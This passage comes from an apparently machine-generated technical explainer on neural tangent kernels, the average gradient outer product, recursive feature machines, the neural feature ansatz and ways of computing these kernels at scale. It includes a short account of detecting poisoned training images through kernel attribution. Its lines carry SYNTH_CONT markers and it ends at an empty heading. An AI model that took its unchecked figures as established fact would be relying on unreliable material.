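The eigenvectors of the AGOP and the kernel matrix also correspond. If $v$ is an eigenvector of the AGOP with a nonzero eigenvalue, then $Jv$ is an eigenvector of the kernel matrix, and its entries are the slopes of the output along $v$ at each data point. In this example, $v = (1, 0)$ gives (2, 0, −4). We can't recover these slopes from the AGOP alone, because averaging discards which input each gradient came from. Losing that information is a serious problem when the features the network uses depend on the context.

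The two measures disagree with each other, and with the eNTK, about A, B and C:

| Pair | Squared distance | Reweighted squared distance | Cosine of input gradients | Cosine of parameter gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| B and C | 5 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 9 | 60 | −1 | 1 |

The two cosines for A and C have opposite signs because A and C share a weight but the output slopes in opposite directions at the two inputs. The reweighted distance puts A and C furthest apart. Reweighting is equivalent to multiplying every input by the matrix $G^{1/2}$, which can stretch or remove a direction but can't map a number and its negative to the same positive value the way squaring does.

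The eNTK also differs from the AGOP in that it depends on how a network computes its function, whereas the AGOP with respect to the raw input does not. The previous section compared a two-neuron network for $\lvert x\rvert$, which has a separate neuron for each sign, with the single-weight network $w\lvert x\rvert$. The eNTK cosine between inputs 1 and −1 was 0 for the first network and 1 for the second. Because the two networks compute the same function, their input gradients are identical, and so are their AGOPs. The AGOP therefore can't show whether a network has one routine or two, but for the same reason it can be applied to predictors that have no layers or weights.

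### Recursive feature machines

Radhakrishnan and colleagues used this freedom to give kernel regression a way of learning features. Ordinary kernel regression fixes its measure of similarity before it sees any targets. Their recursive feature machine (RFM) repeatedly replaces that measure with one based on the AGOP of its own predictions. They use the Laplace kernel with a reweighting matrix $M$:

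$$K_M(x,x') = \exp\big(-\gamma\lVert x-x'\rVert_M\big)$$

The constant $\gamma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Set $M$ to the identity matrix, so that all directions count equally.
2. Fit kernel regression to the training data with $K_M$, which gives a predictor $f$.
3. Compute the AGOP of $f$ over the training inputs, and make it the new $M$.
4. Return to step 2, and stop after a chosen number of rounds.

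A small example shows how the reweighting builds up. Suppose the training inputs are the four points (±1, ±1) and the target is the first coordinate, so the second is irrelevant. The example uses the Gaussian kernel $\exp(-\tfrac12\lVert x-x'\rVert_M^2)$ because it makes the sums simplest. The first fit reproduces every target but still varies with the second coordinate, because a Gaussian kernel's predictions shrink toward zero away from the data. Its AGOP is diagonal, with entries of about 0.098 and 0.057. Refitting with those weights gives 0.82 and 0.003, and another round gives 0.16 and 0.000008. The first coordinate's weight is 1.7 times the second's after one round, 285 times after two and about 19,000 times after three.

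Radhakrishnan and colleagues saw the same process on images of trucks and airplanes in which the colour of a small star in one corner indicated the label. The RFM fitted the training images perfectly from the first round, but at first it classified only 55.8% of test images correctly. Test accuracy reached 100% as later rounds moved the weight onto the star.

On 121 tabular datasets, the RFM averaged 85.37% accuracy, compared with 83.76% for the same Laplace kernel without reweighting and 82.70% for regression with a neural tangent kernel. The average gain from learning features was modest, although the unweighted kernel tended to fall further behind on larger datasets. Members of the same group have since applied RFMs to modular arithmetic and to monitoring language models.

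### The neural feature ansatz

Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed the RFM because they believed that neural networks already do something similar. A layer with weight matrix $W$ turns activations $a$ and $a'$ into $Wa$ and $Wa'$, and the squared distance between the results is

$$\lVert Wa-Wa'\rVert^2 = (a-a')^\top W^\top W\,(a-a')$$

So the weight Gram matrix $W^\top W$ reweights distances in a layer just as $M$ does in an RFM. The neural feature ansatz (an ansatz is an educated guess about the form of a solution) is the claim that in trained networks this matrix tracks a power of the AGOP:

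$$W^\top W \propto G^{\alpha}$$

Here $G$ uses gradients with respect to the layer's input activations. The 2022 paper states the ansatz as plain proportionality, with $\alpha = 1$. Later work commonly uses $\alpha = ½$, which Tansley and colleagues attribute to the 2024 *Science* version.

The highest correlations come from first layers. Radhakrishnan and colleagues compared the first layer's $W^\top W$ with the AGOP over the input pixels in four networks that detected features in images of faces. The correlations were 0.970 for neckties, 0.991 for rosy cheeks, 0.993 for stubble and 0.998 for smiling. Deeper layers agreed less closely. In a narrower network for rosy cheeks, the first layer's correlation was again 0.99, but for layers 2 to 5 they report only that it exceeded 0.78.

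They also trained networks with five hidden layers on the 121 tabular datasets, where the median correlation was above 0.85. Here they initialized the first layer's weights near zero and subtracted each layer's initial weights from its trained weights before computing the Gram matrix. The correlation therefore describes the change in the weights during training more than the final weights.

The proofs cover restricted cases. In one, only the first layer trains, its weights $W$ start at zero, and there is one training example $x$. Every gradient step adds a multiple of $x$ to each row of $W$, so $W^\top W$ is a multiple of $xx^\top$. The input gradient is a linear combination of those rows, so it is a multiple of $x$, and its outer product with itself is also a multiple of $xx^\top$. This argument doesn't work with several examples because the rows then combine different inputs.

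### Why the weights align with the gradients

Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024), in *Feature learning as alignment*, explain the correlation by separating the AGOP into parts. As in the previous section, let a layer compute $z = Wa(x)$, and let $\delta(x)$ be the backpropagated signal, the gradient of the network's output with respect to $z$. The chain rule gives the gradient with respect to the layer's input as $W^\top\delta(x)$, so the layer's AGOP is

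$$G = W^\top S\,W, \qquad S = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \delta(x_i)\,\delta(x_i)^\top$$

If $S$ were the identity matrix, $G$ would equal $W^\top W$ and the ansatz would hold trivially with $\alpha = 1$. In trained networks, $S$ can be far from the identity. Beaglehole and colleagues trained a network on a sum of products of neighbouring coordinates and found a correlation of 0.93 between $W^\top W$ and the AGOP. When they replaced the eigenvectors of $S$ with random ones but kept its eigenvalues, the correlation fell to 0.53. The high correlation therefore depends on the directions of the weights matching those of the signals.

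They call the inner product of two signals, $\delta(x)\cdot\delta(x')$, the pre-activation tangent kernel (PTK), and it connects the AGOP to the eNTK. The matrix of PTK values and $nS$ have the same nonzero eigenvalues, for the same reason that $JJ^\top$ and $J^\top J$ do. At a single layer, the three kernels are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{PTK:}\quad & \delta(x)\cdot\delta(x') \\
\text{eNTK:}\quad & \big(a(x)\cdot a(x')\big)\big(\delta(x)\cdot\delta(x')\big) \\
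\text{input-gradient kernel:}\quad & \delta(x)^\top WW^\top\delta(x')
\end{aligned}$$

The PTK, the eNTK and the input-gradient kernel are all computed from the backpropagated signals. The eNTK also depends on the incoming activations. The input-gradient kernel does not, but it passes the signals back through the weights, which can mix neurons that the PTK keeps separate. For example, in the two-neuron network for $\lvert x\rvert$, the PTK and the eNTK at the input weights are both zero for inputs 1 and −1. The input-gradient kernel is −1 because both neurons receive the same input coordinate, with weights of opposite sign.

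The alignment itself comes from the form of a gradient step. A full step of gradient descent changes the weights by a multiple of

$$-\sum_i \ell'(x_i)\,\delta(x_i)\,a(x_i)^\top$$

where $\ell'(x_i)$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. The change is built from the same signals that make up $S$. If every input had the same signal $\delta$, for example, the change would be $\delta$ times a row vector. Multiplying by $S$ would then only rescale it, and the two matrices that the ansatz compares would be exactly proportional.

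The initial weights are random and have no such relation to the signals. Beaglehole and colleagues therefore subtract them, write $\bar W = W - W_0$, and compare $\bar W^\top\bar W$ with $\bar W^\top S\bar W$. This is the centred form of the ansatz. Let $A$ hold the activations as rows, let $D$ be the diagonal matrix of loss derivatives, and let $P$ be the PTK matrix over the training set. At the start of training, up to constant factors,

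$$\bar W^\top\bar W \propto A^\top D\,P\,D A, \qquad \bar W^\top S\,\bar W \propto A^\top D\,P^2 D A$$

The two differ by one factor of $P$. Since $P$ and $P^2$ have the same eigenvectors, the results are often similar. Beaglehole and colleagues prove that the correlation between them approaches 1 for infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer and inputs spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, under further conditions on the targets and the activation function. They also construct a dataset that makes the two less correlated, so the alignment depends partly on the data.

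The proofs cover only the beginning of training, and the evidence for later stages is experimental. In fully connected networks, an image network and a small GPT-style language model, the centred correlation was consistently higher than the ordinary one. In most settings, the ordinary correlation approached the centred one as the weights moved away from their initial values. Forcing the first layer to take large steps of fixed size brought both correlations close to 1 on the task with products of coordinates. With ordinary training from large initial weights, $W^\top W$ stayed close to the identity, much as a lazy network's kernel stays close to its starting value.

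Radhakrishnan and colleagues suggest that an RFM might approximate the eNTK of a fully trained network without training the network. The shared signals make this plausible, but it would need a direct test because the eNTK also contains the activation overlaps.

### Where the ansatz fails

Tansley and colleagues prove that $W_1^\top W_1 = G^{1/L}$ holds exactly for a linear network of $L$ layers, so the exponent depends on depth. The proof assumes that the network trains by gradient descent with infinitesimal steps and that its layers start out balanced, meaning that $W_l W_l^\top = W_{l+1}^\top W_{l+1}$ for each adjacent pair.

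If every layer doubles one direction and leaves another unchanged, each layer's Gram matrix has eigenvalues 4 and 1. With two layers, the AGOP has eigenvalues 16 and 1, and a square root recovers 4 and 1. With five layers, the eigenvalues are 1,024 and 1. Recovering 4 and 1 then requires a fifth root, since a square root would give 32 and 1.

Without balanced layers, the law still holds in the limit if training uses weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights. In one experiment with five linear layers, the cosine between the two matrices was already 0.915 before training and rose to 1.000, so a high cosine after training means little without the untrained value for comparison.

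Nonlinear networks can break the law at any exponent. Tansley and colleagues' counterexample is the function $\mathrm{relu}(x_1) + \mathrm{relu}(x_2)$, with inputs that fall equally often in each of the four quadrants. A network with two hidden neurons can compute it exactly with $W$ equal to the identity. Each neuron is active for half the inputs, and both are active together for a quarter, so

$$W^\top W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G = \frac14\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

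The eigenvalues of $G$ are ¾ and ¼, and raising both to the same positive power doesn't make them equal. Adding a third neuron with input $x_1 + x_2$ and output weight zero makes the ansatz hold exactly, even though that neuron doesn't affect the output.

In the same example, the level of agreement depends heavily on how it is measured. With 100 coordinates instead of two, $G$ equals ¼ of the identity plus ¼ in every entry. Pearson correlation, which Radhakrishnan and colleagues report, doesn't change when a constant is added to every entry, so the correlation between the two matrices is exactly 1, while their cosine is about 0.2.

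Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, start instead from a condition that must hold when training has converged. With weight decay of strength $\lambda$, the gradient of the full loss is zero at that point. Multiplying this equation by $W^\top$ gives

$$W^\top W = -\frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^n \big(\nabla_a\ell_i\big)\,a(x_i)^\top$$

where $\nabla_a\ell_i$ is the gradient of the loss on example $i$ with respect to the activations entering the layer. The formula has no exponent to choose. An RFM that used it in place of the AGOP performed about as well on tabular data, with 85.22% average accuracy against 85.10%. For kernels that depend on inner products, Boix-Adsera and colleagues show that the two updates have the same structure and differ only in how they weight pairs of training examples, which may explain why the ansatz usually works.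 But the formula requires nonzero weight decay, and through most of training it correlates poorly with the weights.

They also constructed a case in which the ansatz fails almost completely. The target is $0.02\,x_1x_2 + x_3x_4$, and all but one in 100,000 inputs are (1, 1, 0, 0). At that input the gradient is (0.02, 0.02, 0, 0), so $x_1$ and $x_2$ dominate the AGOP. The network still has to compute $x_3x_4$ for the rare inputs, which takes much larger weights because that term's coefficient is 50 times as large. After training, the cosine between the AGOP and $W^\top W$ was below 0.068, while the convergence formula reached 0.994. The AGOP describes what the network responds to on typical data, so it can nearly omit a mechanism the network has learned but rarely uses.

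Nyström (2026), in *A Commutator Framework for Selective Spectral Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, proposes a condition weaker than a power law. The AGOP and $W^\top W$ must commute, meaning that the order of multiplication doesn't matter. Symmetric matrices commute exactly when they have a common set of eigenvectors, whatever their eigenvalues. The relu counterexample meets this condition because the identity commutes with every matrix. But doubling one neuron's input weight and halving its output weight breaks the condition without changing the function.

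Nyström's experiments don't support the claim that training always produces alignment either. The networks' error fell by about three orders of magnitude, but one of his main measures of misalignment, which compares the neurons' activation patterns with the weights, did not fall by a similar amount. In the inner layers of deeper networks, the overall mismatch between signals and weights was small largely because two larger contributions cancelled. A small mismatch between the AGOP and $W^\top W$ can also hide a larger one between $S$ and $WW^\top$, because multiplying by $W$ shrinks the mismatch in directions where the weights are small.

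### Deep neural collapse

Late in a classifier's training, the final activations of all examples in a class often converge to a single point, and the points for different classes spread out evenly. Researchers call this neural collapse, or deep neural collapse when it also develops through the earlier layers. In *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse*, Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues (2024) reproduced deep neural collapse without training a network by backpropagation.

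Deep RFM builds one layer at a time. It fits kernel regression to the current representation of the data, computes the predictor's AGOP $M$, and multiplies that representation by $M^{1/2}$. It then applies a random, untrained nonlinear layer and repeats the process on the result. After 18 layers, on standard sets of handwritten digits and small photographs, the cosine between centred examples was close to 1 within a class and close to −1/9 between classes, which is the value for ten evenly spread classes.

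Multiplication by $M^{1/2}$ accounted for all of the collapse within classes, and the random layers slightly reversed it. In ordinary networks initialized with small weights, most of the collapse happened when the data passed through the part of each weight matrix that $W^\top W$ determines. The evidence that the AGOP causes collapse in these networks is less direct, because it depends on the neural feature ansatz holding.

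Collapse limits what a reweighted distance can reveal about a network's mechanisms. At a network's last weight matrix, the output is linear in the activations, so the AGOP-weighted distance between two inputs is exactly the distance between their outputs. Collapse has a similar effect in earlier layers, where the class label comes to determine nearly all of the similarity between two inputs. If the training data labelled pictures with a planted checkerboard as airplanes, a fully collapsed layer would place them at the same point as pictures of real airplanes.

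## How are these kernels computed for a large network?

For a large network, the first obstacle is storing the gradients. In Lin's example of 1,000 inputs, 100 million weights and 100 outputs, the Jacobian has 10¹³ entries, which take up about 40,000 GB at four bytes each. The kernel is much smaller. Its flattened form needs 40 GB, and its per-class form needs 4 MB for one output. Most of the methods below therefore avoid storing the whole Jacobian.

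The kernel's size also becomes a problem as the number of inputs increases, because it grows with the square of that number. Mahowald and colleagues estimate that computing the kernel for a ResNet50 image classifier on the 1.3 million images of ImageNet would require at least 4.2 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations and 1.69 × 10¹² stored numbers.

### Replacing many outputs with one

Mohamadi, Bae and Sutherland (2022), in *A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, add up a classifier's $C$ logits, the scores it computes before converting them to probabilities, and treat the total as a single output. The pseudo-NTK is the eNTK of that output, with a scaling factor:

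$$\hat K(x,x') = \frac1C\,\nabla_w\Big[\sum_i f_i(x)\Big]\cdot\nabla_w\Big[\sum_j f_j(x')\Big] = \frac1C\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}(x,x')$$

Differentiating the sum of the logits takes one backward pass per input instead of $C$ and gives an ordinary $N \times N$ matrix. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, this reduces memory from 1.8 TB to 18 GB. Some researchers use a single logit instead of the sum.

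The random initial weights justify this approximation. If the last layer's rows are independent normal vectors, their sum divided by $\sqrt C$ has the same distribution as any one of them. Mohamadi and colleagues prove that, for wide relu networks at initialisation, the eNTK is close to a matrix with a copy of the pseudo-NTK for each output and zeros between different outputs. The relative error shrinks like one over the square root of the width, as do the errors in the largest eigenvalue and in the predictions of kernel regression.

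None of these proofs covers trained networks. In experiments with four architectures, the two kernels grew less similar in overall size and eigenvalues during training. But their regression predictions converged and were almost identical after 50 passes through the training data. Mohamadi and colleagues could not explain this. Their results support using the pseudo-NTK for prediction, but they don't show that its eigenvectors match those of the eNTK in a trained network.

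Summing the logits can hide part of the mechanism. In the earlier two-neuron network with outputs $\lvert x\rvert$ and $x$, both per-class kernels have 2 for each input on the diagonal, but the pseudo-NTK has 3 for input 1 and 1 for input −1. At −1, changing the second neuron's input weight moves the two outputs by equal and opposite amounts, so the weight has no effect on the sum. The sum is also an odd choice for a classifier, because adding the same amount to every logit changes the sum but none of the probabilities.

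Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, apply the sum to language models with eight billion weights. They justify it by measuring the similarity between the gradients of different outputs, which was below 0.02. Even a much smaller similarity can cause a large error because there are so many pairs of outputs. With 100,000 outputs whose gradients are equally long, an average similarity of 0.00001 would make the unwanted terms as large as the wanted ones for an input compared with itself. The approximation is therefore accurate only if the unwanted terms mostly cancel. Wang and colleagues report that it does preserve the relative sizes of the kernel values.

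### Random projection

A random projection shortens each gradient while roughly preserving inner products:

1. Draw a matrix $R$ of random numbers with $k$ rows and one column per weight, scaled by $1/\sqrt k$.
2. For each input and output, compute the gradient $g$, store the $k$ numbers $Rg$, and discard $g$.
3. Use the inner products of the stored vectors as kernel values.

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma shows that any length $k$ above $8\ln n/\varepsilon^2$ is enough to keep every squared distance between $n$ vectors within a factor of $1\pm\varepsilon$. This length does not depend on the number of weights. Lin's example has 100,000 gradients, one for each combination of input and output, so keeping squared distances within 10% requires about 9,200 numbers per gradient. This reduces storage from 40,000 GB to under 4 GB.

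The typical error in a cosine is about $1/\sqrt k$, or 0.01 for $k$ = 10,000. Strong similarities are still detectable, but a cosine of 0.005 can't be distinguished from noise. Each stored number also mixes all the weights, so a researcher who wants to compare layers has to project each layer separately. Projection doesn't reduce the number of backward passes either.

The matrix $R$ can itself be too large. *Traceprop* (2026), a method for tracing a model's behaviour to its training data, puts even a sparse version at tens of gigabytes for a model with a billion weights. It avoids the large matrix by using the structure of the gradient within a layer, which is a sum over positions of a backpropagated signal times an activation. It projects the signals and the activations separately and multiplies the shortened vectors:

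$$\sum_t \delta_t\,a_t^\top \;\longrightarrow\; \sum_t (P\delta_t)(Qa_t)^\top$$

For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, shortening each factor to 64 numbers reduces the gradient from 16.8 million numbers to 4,096, and $P$ and $Q$ together have only about half a million entries. The inner products are still correct on average, but they can be noisier than those from an unstructured projection to 4,096 numbers. If two inputs have identical activations and perpendicular signals at one position, the typical error in the cosine between their gradients is about 0.125, compared with 0.016 for the unstructured projection.

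*GraSS* (2025) makes the gradients sparse before projecting them, but projection remained a key bottleneck. *FlashSketch* (2026) replaces that step with a method designed for graphics processors.

### Lanczos iteration

Many interpretability studies need only the leading eigenvectors. Lanczos iteration finds them without forming the kernel or the Jacobian, because it uses the kernel only to multiply vectors. If the rows of $J$ are the parameter gradients, then

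$$Kv = JJ^\top v = J\,(J^\top v)$$

The product $u = J^\top v$ is the gradient of the weighted sum $\sum_i v_i f(x_i)$, so a backward pass computes it. The product $Ju$ is the rate at which each output changes as the weights move along $u$, and automatic differentiation computes it in a forward pass.

The first section's inputs A, B and C have parameter gradients (1, 0), (0, 1) and (4, 0). Starting from $v$ = (1, 1, 1), the backward pass gives $u$ = (5, 1) and the forward pass gives (5, 1, 20). Scaled to unit length, this vector is (0.24, 0.05, 0.97), already close to the leading eigenvector (0.24, 0, 0.97).

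Repeating the multiplication would converge to the leading eigenvector alone. Lanczos iteration finds several by keeping the intermediate vectors:

1. Start with a random vector $v_1$ of length 1.
2. Multiply the newest vector by $K$.
3. Subtract the components of the result along all earlier vectors, rescale it to length 1, and add it to the list.
4. After $m$ rounds, find the eigenvectors of the small $m \times m$ matrix with entries $v_i\cdot Kv_j$, and use their entries to combine the listed vectors.

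Lin uses $2k$ rounds to approximate the top $k$ eigenvectors, processing the data in small batches. More rounds reduce the error. In the 100-million-weight example, $u$ takes up 400 MB. Unlike the pseudo-NTK, this method works with the actual eNTK, including the interactions between outputs. But it doesn't produce a table of pairwise similarities, and it leaves out the smaller eigenvalues. It also converges slowly where neighbouring eigenvalues are almost equal.

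*The Global Empirical NTK* (2026) describes gentk, a software package that gives access to the kernel only through such products. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) applies Lanczos iteration to a matrix with one row per weight, and each data term requires one forward and one backward pass.

*Convergence and Sketching-Based Efficient Computation of Neural Tangent Kernel Weights* (2025) estimates the whole kernel $K$ from a single product with a random vector $g$. The method takes a small training step that changes the outputs by about $Kg$ times the step size, then multiplies the measured rate of change by $g^\top$. Since $gg^\top$ averages to the identity matrix, the result averages to $K$, apart from an error due to the finite step. A single estimate has rank one before the algorithm makes it symmetric, so it is very noisy for a kernel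 with many important eigenvectors.

The AGOP is easier to compute because a single backward pass gives the input gradient at every layer. At a layer with 640 activations, the AGOP has only 640 rows. But for 224 × 224 colour images, the AGOP over the pixels would take about 90 GB to store. In that case, a researcher can apply Lanczos iteration to it or work with the input-gradient kernel, which has only one row per image.

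### Using the final hidden layer

A language model's vocabulary is so large that even the vectors in Lanczos iteration are long. Gemma-3-270M, the model Lin studies, has 262,144 possible next tokens, so with 1,024 inputs each vector for the flattened eNTK has 268 million entries. But the model computes all its logits from a final hidden layer $r(x)$ with 640 activations, as $f(x) = U\,r(x)$. So for any weight before $U$, the gradients of the logits are $U$ times the gradients of $r$.

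Let $K_r$ be the flattened tangent kernel that treats the entries of $r$ as the outputs. Its eigenvectors are not enough by themselves because $U$ stretches some directions. If $U$ multiplies one hidden coordinate by ten and leaves another unchanged, the first contributes a hundred times as much to the kernel of the logits as it does to $K_r$. Lin corrects for this with

$$\tilde K = S^{1/2}K_r\,S^{1/2}, \qquad S = I_N\otimes U^\top U$$

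where $S$ applies the 640 × 640 matrix $U^\top U$ separately to each input's block. The matrix $\tilde K$ has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the full kernel, and multiplying its eigenvectors by $(I_N\otimes U)\,S^{-1/2}$ gives those of the full kernel. The vectors in Lanczos iteration shrink by a factor of about 410.

This is exact apart from the error of the iteration. It omits only the contribution of the weights in $U$, which is easy to compute separately using the final activations.

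### Using fewer inputs

Mahowald and colleagues also reduce the number of inputs. They replace the training set with a small set of synthetic images, designed so that the span of their gradients covers most of what the real gradients cover. If $\tilde X$ is the synthetic set, the kernel on the original inputs $X$ is approximately

$$K(X,\tilde X)\,K(\tilde X,\tilde X)^{-1}K(\tilde X,X)$$

This reduces the number of Jacobian evaluations by a factor of 20 to 100. The method then projects the gradients randomly and compresses the results again into a few combinations. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with the ResNet-18 network, the whole procedure cut time and storage by a factor of about 100,000. Five combined gradients were enough for a kernel predictor with 76% accuracy, whose predictions matched the network's on 78% of test images.

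The compression worked because between 31 and 41 eigenvectors accounted for 95% of each per-class kernel. It also had to preserve relationships between groups of images. When Mahowald and colleagues clustered the inputs and kept only the leading eigenvectors within each cluster, they lost about 14% of the kernel's overall variance. An eigenvector computed on the synthetic set assigns values only to synthetic images, so a researcher has to extend it to real images before interpreting it.

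### Can a kernel stand in for the network?

Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, tested approximate kernels by building a surrogate, a simpler model meant to reproduce the network's behaviour. It takes an input's kernel values with all $N$ training inputs and computes a score for each class $c$:

$$s_c(x) = \sum_{i=1}^N W_{ci}\,\kappa(x,x_i) + b_c$$

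They fitted $W$ and $b$ to the labels the network had trained on. Their main kernel, the trace NTK, sums the per-class eNTK values over all classes and applies cosine normalisation. They compared it with an unnormalised version, a randomly projected version, a projected pseudo-NTK, and two kernels based on activations. The projections kept 10,240 numbers per gradient.

Equal test accuracy would not show that the surrogate and the network agree on individual inputs. Engel and colleagues therefore took the probability that each model gave to the correct class and calculated Kendall's tau:

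$$\tau = \frac{\text{concordant pairs}-\text{discordant pairs}}{\text{concordant pairs}+\text{discordant pairs}}$$

A pair of test inputs is concordant if both models rank the two in the same order. A tau of 0.776 means that about 89% of pairs are concordant. The researchers preferred tau to the Pearson correlation because two accurate classifiers can have a Pearson correlation near 1 just because both are right. In their thought experiment with two independent binary classifiers, tau was 0.5, so a moderate tau can also occur without any real connection between the models.

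The comparison of all six kernels used ResNet18, trained on CIFAR-10, and four copies of the language model BERT-base, fine-tuned on CoLA to judge whether sentences are grammatical. The computation times are for one A100 graphics processor.

| Kernel | Tau, ResNet18 | Tau, BERT-base | Computing time (ResNet18; BERT-base) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace NTK | 0.776 | 0.809 | 389 hours; 1,200 hours |
| Trace NTK, unnormalised | 0.658 | 0.5 | not reported |
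| Projected trace NTK | 0.737 | 0.800 | 1.12 hours; 22 minutes |
| Projected pseudo-NTK | 0.407 | 0.72 | 7.4 minutes; 12 minutes |
| Activations from many layers | 0.768 | 0.65 | not reported |
| Final activations | 0.630 | 0.52 | not reported |

Projection reduced agreement only slightly and cut computation time by a factor of several hundred or more. Across eight combinations of network and dataset, tau for the trace NTK ranged from 0.700 to 0.882.

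When Engel and colleagues trained the surrogates to copy the network's outputs instead of the true labels, agreement generally fell. On ResNet18, tau for the trace NTK dropped to 0.442, while tau for the projected pseudo-NTK rose to 0.671, the highest of the kernels with reported results. They suggest that the original surrogates had benefited from sharing the network's training objective. If so, the correlations reflect how the surrogates were trained as well as the quality of the kernel, and the ranking in the table could change with the training procedure. In a separate test on handwritten digits, small adversarial changes to the image fooled the kernel classifiers much more easily than they fooled the corresponding networks.

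The surrogate's form allows data attribution, which assigns each training example a share of the score:

$$A_c(x,x_i) = W_{ci}\,\kappa(x,x_i) + \frac{b_c}{N}$$

These shares add up to $s_c(x)$. With the trace NTK, no small group of training images dominated the total, so showing a user only the few highest-scoring examples could be misleading.

Engel and colleagues then tested whether the kernels could trace a planted rule to the training images it came from. They added a yellow square to a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images, gave those images a chosen label, and trained a network on the data. For each test image, they found the five most similar training images and flagged the test image if at least three of those had the square. Using the trace NTK, this method flagged every poisoned test image, and 99.99% of the images it flagged were poisoned. The kernel of activations from many layers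 did almost as well, at 99.71%, so parameter gradients were not essential for this task.

Final activations failed to identify poisoned images reliably. Engel and colleagues report a precision of 1.65% and a recall, the share of poisoned images found, of 50.61%. These figures may be transposed, because as printed they imply about 300,000 false alarms when there were only 10,000 clean images. Neural collapse in the final layer would cause this kind of failure.

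### Choices that change the answer

The choice of output matters even when everything else stays fixed. In the ResNet18 comparison, replacing the projected trace NTK with the projected pseudo-NTK lowered tau from 0.737 to 0.407. A single logit shows which inputs share the weights behind one answer, while the trace combines all the answers without cancellation between them. To study why a model gives one answer a higher probability than another, it is more direct to use the difference between their logits, which determines the ratio of their probabilities.

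For large models, researchers usually also have to choose which layers to include. Lin computes the kernel for one weight matrix in each layer of Gemma. Wang and colleagues use only LoRA weights, which are small matrices added to a model for fine-tuning, so the gradient has about 0.5% as many entries as the full one. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) restricts the computation further, to 32 training examples and, in one setting, 36,800 of the 628,000 trainable LoRA weights. Because these kernels leave out some of the weights, a small value doesn't rule out a shared mechanism elsewhere in the network.

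Cosine normalisation improved the surrogates in both main comparisons, most of all for BERT-base, where tau rose from 0.5 to 0.809. But the one-step predictions and learning speeds described earlier depend on the raw kernel values, so a study of training should not normalise them.

Gradients of the loss give a different measure from gradients of the logits. With one output, the inner product of two loss gradients is $\ell'(x)\,\ell'(x')\,K(x,x')$. In the first section's network, A has output 1 and C has output 4, and their eNTK value is 4. If the targets are 2 for A and 3 for C, the loss derivatives are −1 and 1, so the inner product of the loss gradients is −4. Cosine normalisation doesn't undo the sign change. Loss gradients also shrink toward zero on examples the network has fitted well, and they require labels, which is why Engel and colleagues used logits.

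For studies that do need the loss, *Spectral Reach* (2026) separates the sizes of the loss derivatives from the size of the network's Jacobian. It estimates the Jacobian's size with random vectors, without forming the eNTK. Researchers can then tell whether two batches interact weakly because the network has already fitted them or because the network's outputs on them respond little to changes in the weights.

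## Does the kernel predict how training on one input changes behaviour on another?

The one-step formula predicts that a small training step on one input should change the outputs for other inputs in proportion to their kernel values with that input. If the eNTK measures functional similarity, it should therefore show which other answers will change when one is corrected. The prediction follows from calculus for a single, sufficiently small step of plain gradient descent. Whether it holds over a full training run depends on how the kernel changes during training.

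### One step and a whole run

A network with three weights shows how the prediction can hold for one step and fail for a run:

$$f(x) = v\,(u_1x_1 + u_2x_2)$$

Let every weight equal 1, and take the inputs A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), which both have output 1. The kernel values are $K(A,A) = 2$ and $K(A,B) = 1$, so a small training step on A should move B's output half as far as A's. If training on A in very small steps raises A's output to 1.1, the kernel predicts 1.05 for B, and the actual value is 1.049. If training continues until A's output reaches 9, the kernel predicts 5 for B, but the actual value is 3.

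The second prediction fails because $v$ and $u_1$ both grow from 1 to 3. This raises $K(A,A)$ from 2 to 18 but $K(A,B)$ only from 1 to 3, so by the end a small training step on A moves B's output a sixth as far as A's. Someone who recomputed the kernel after every step would have predicted each step correctly.

The empirical NTK hypothesis is that such changes matter little in practice, so kernel regression with a finite network's starting kernel approximates the outcome of training. Most tests of this compare accuracy. As with the surrogate models, that doesn't show whether the kernel and the network agree on individual inputs.

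### How quickly the kernel changes

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, tracked the kernel while training image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and its 100-class counterpart, CIFAR-100. They measured the distance between the kernel matrices $K$ and $K'$ from two points in training as

$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(KK'^\top)}{\lVert K\rVert\,\lVert K'\rVert}$$

where $\lVert K\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Multiplying every kernel value by the same factor leaves this distance at zero. In the three-weight example, the distance between the initial and final kernels is only 0.07, although the initial kernel overestimated the change in B's output by a factor of two. A small distance therefore doesn't guarantee accurate predictions for particular inputs.

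The kernel changed rapidly during the first few epochs (passes through the training data), then more slowly at a steady rate. It kept changing even when the learning rate stayed constant. Fort and colleagues also trained copies of a partly trained network separately, with the data in different random orders. Copies made after two or three epochs ended up in the same region of low loss, meaning the error stayed low along the straight line between their weights. The kernel's rapid change ended at about the same point in training.

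They then tested how well a fixed kernel could finish the job. They trained a network normally for some number of epochs, replaced it with its linear approximation at the current weights, and continued training the approximation. This fixes the kernel at its current value:

$$f(x) \approx f_{w_t}(x) + \nabla_w f_{w_t}(x)\cdot(w - w_t)$$

Linearising the network after three or four epochs of normal training reduced the error to a third or less of the initial kernel's. A model linearised after 30 to 90 epochs essentially matched a network trained normally for 200. This comparison slightly favours the linearised model because Fort and colleagues stopped its training at the point of lowest test error.

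Large steps explain only part of the early failure. Fort and colleagues found that normal training outperformed linearised training in the first few epochs even when normal training used a very low learning rate. The results are more encouraging for fine-tuning, which starts from a network that already has useful features, than for training from random weights.

### Ranking tasks by difficulty

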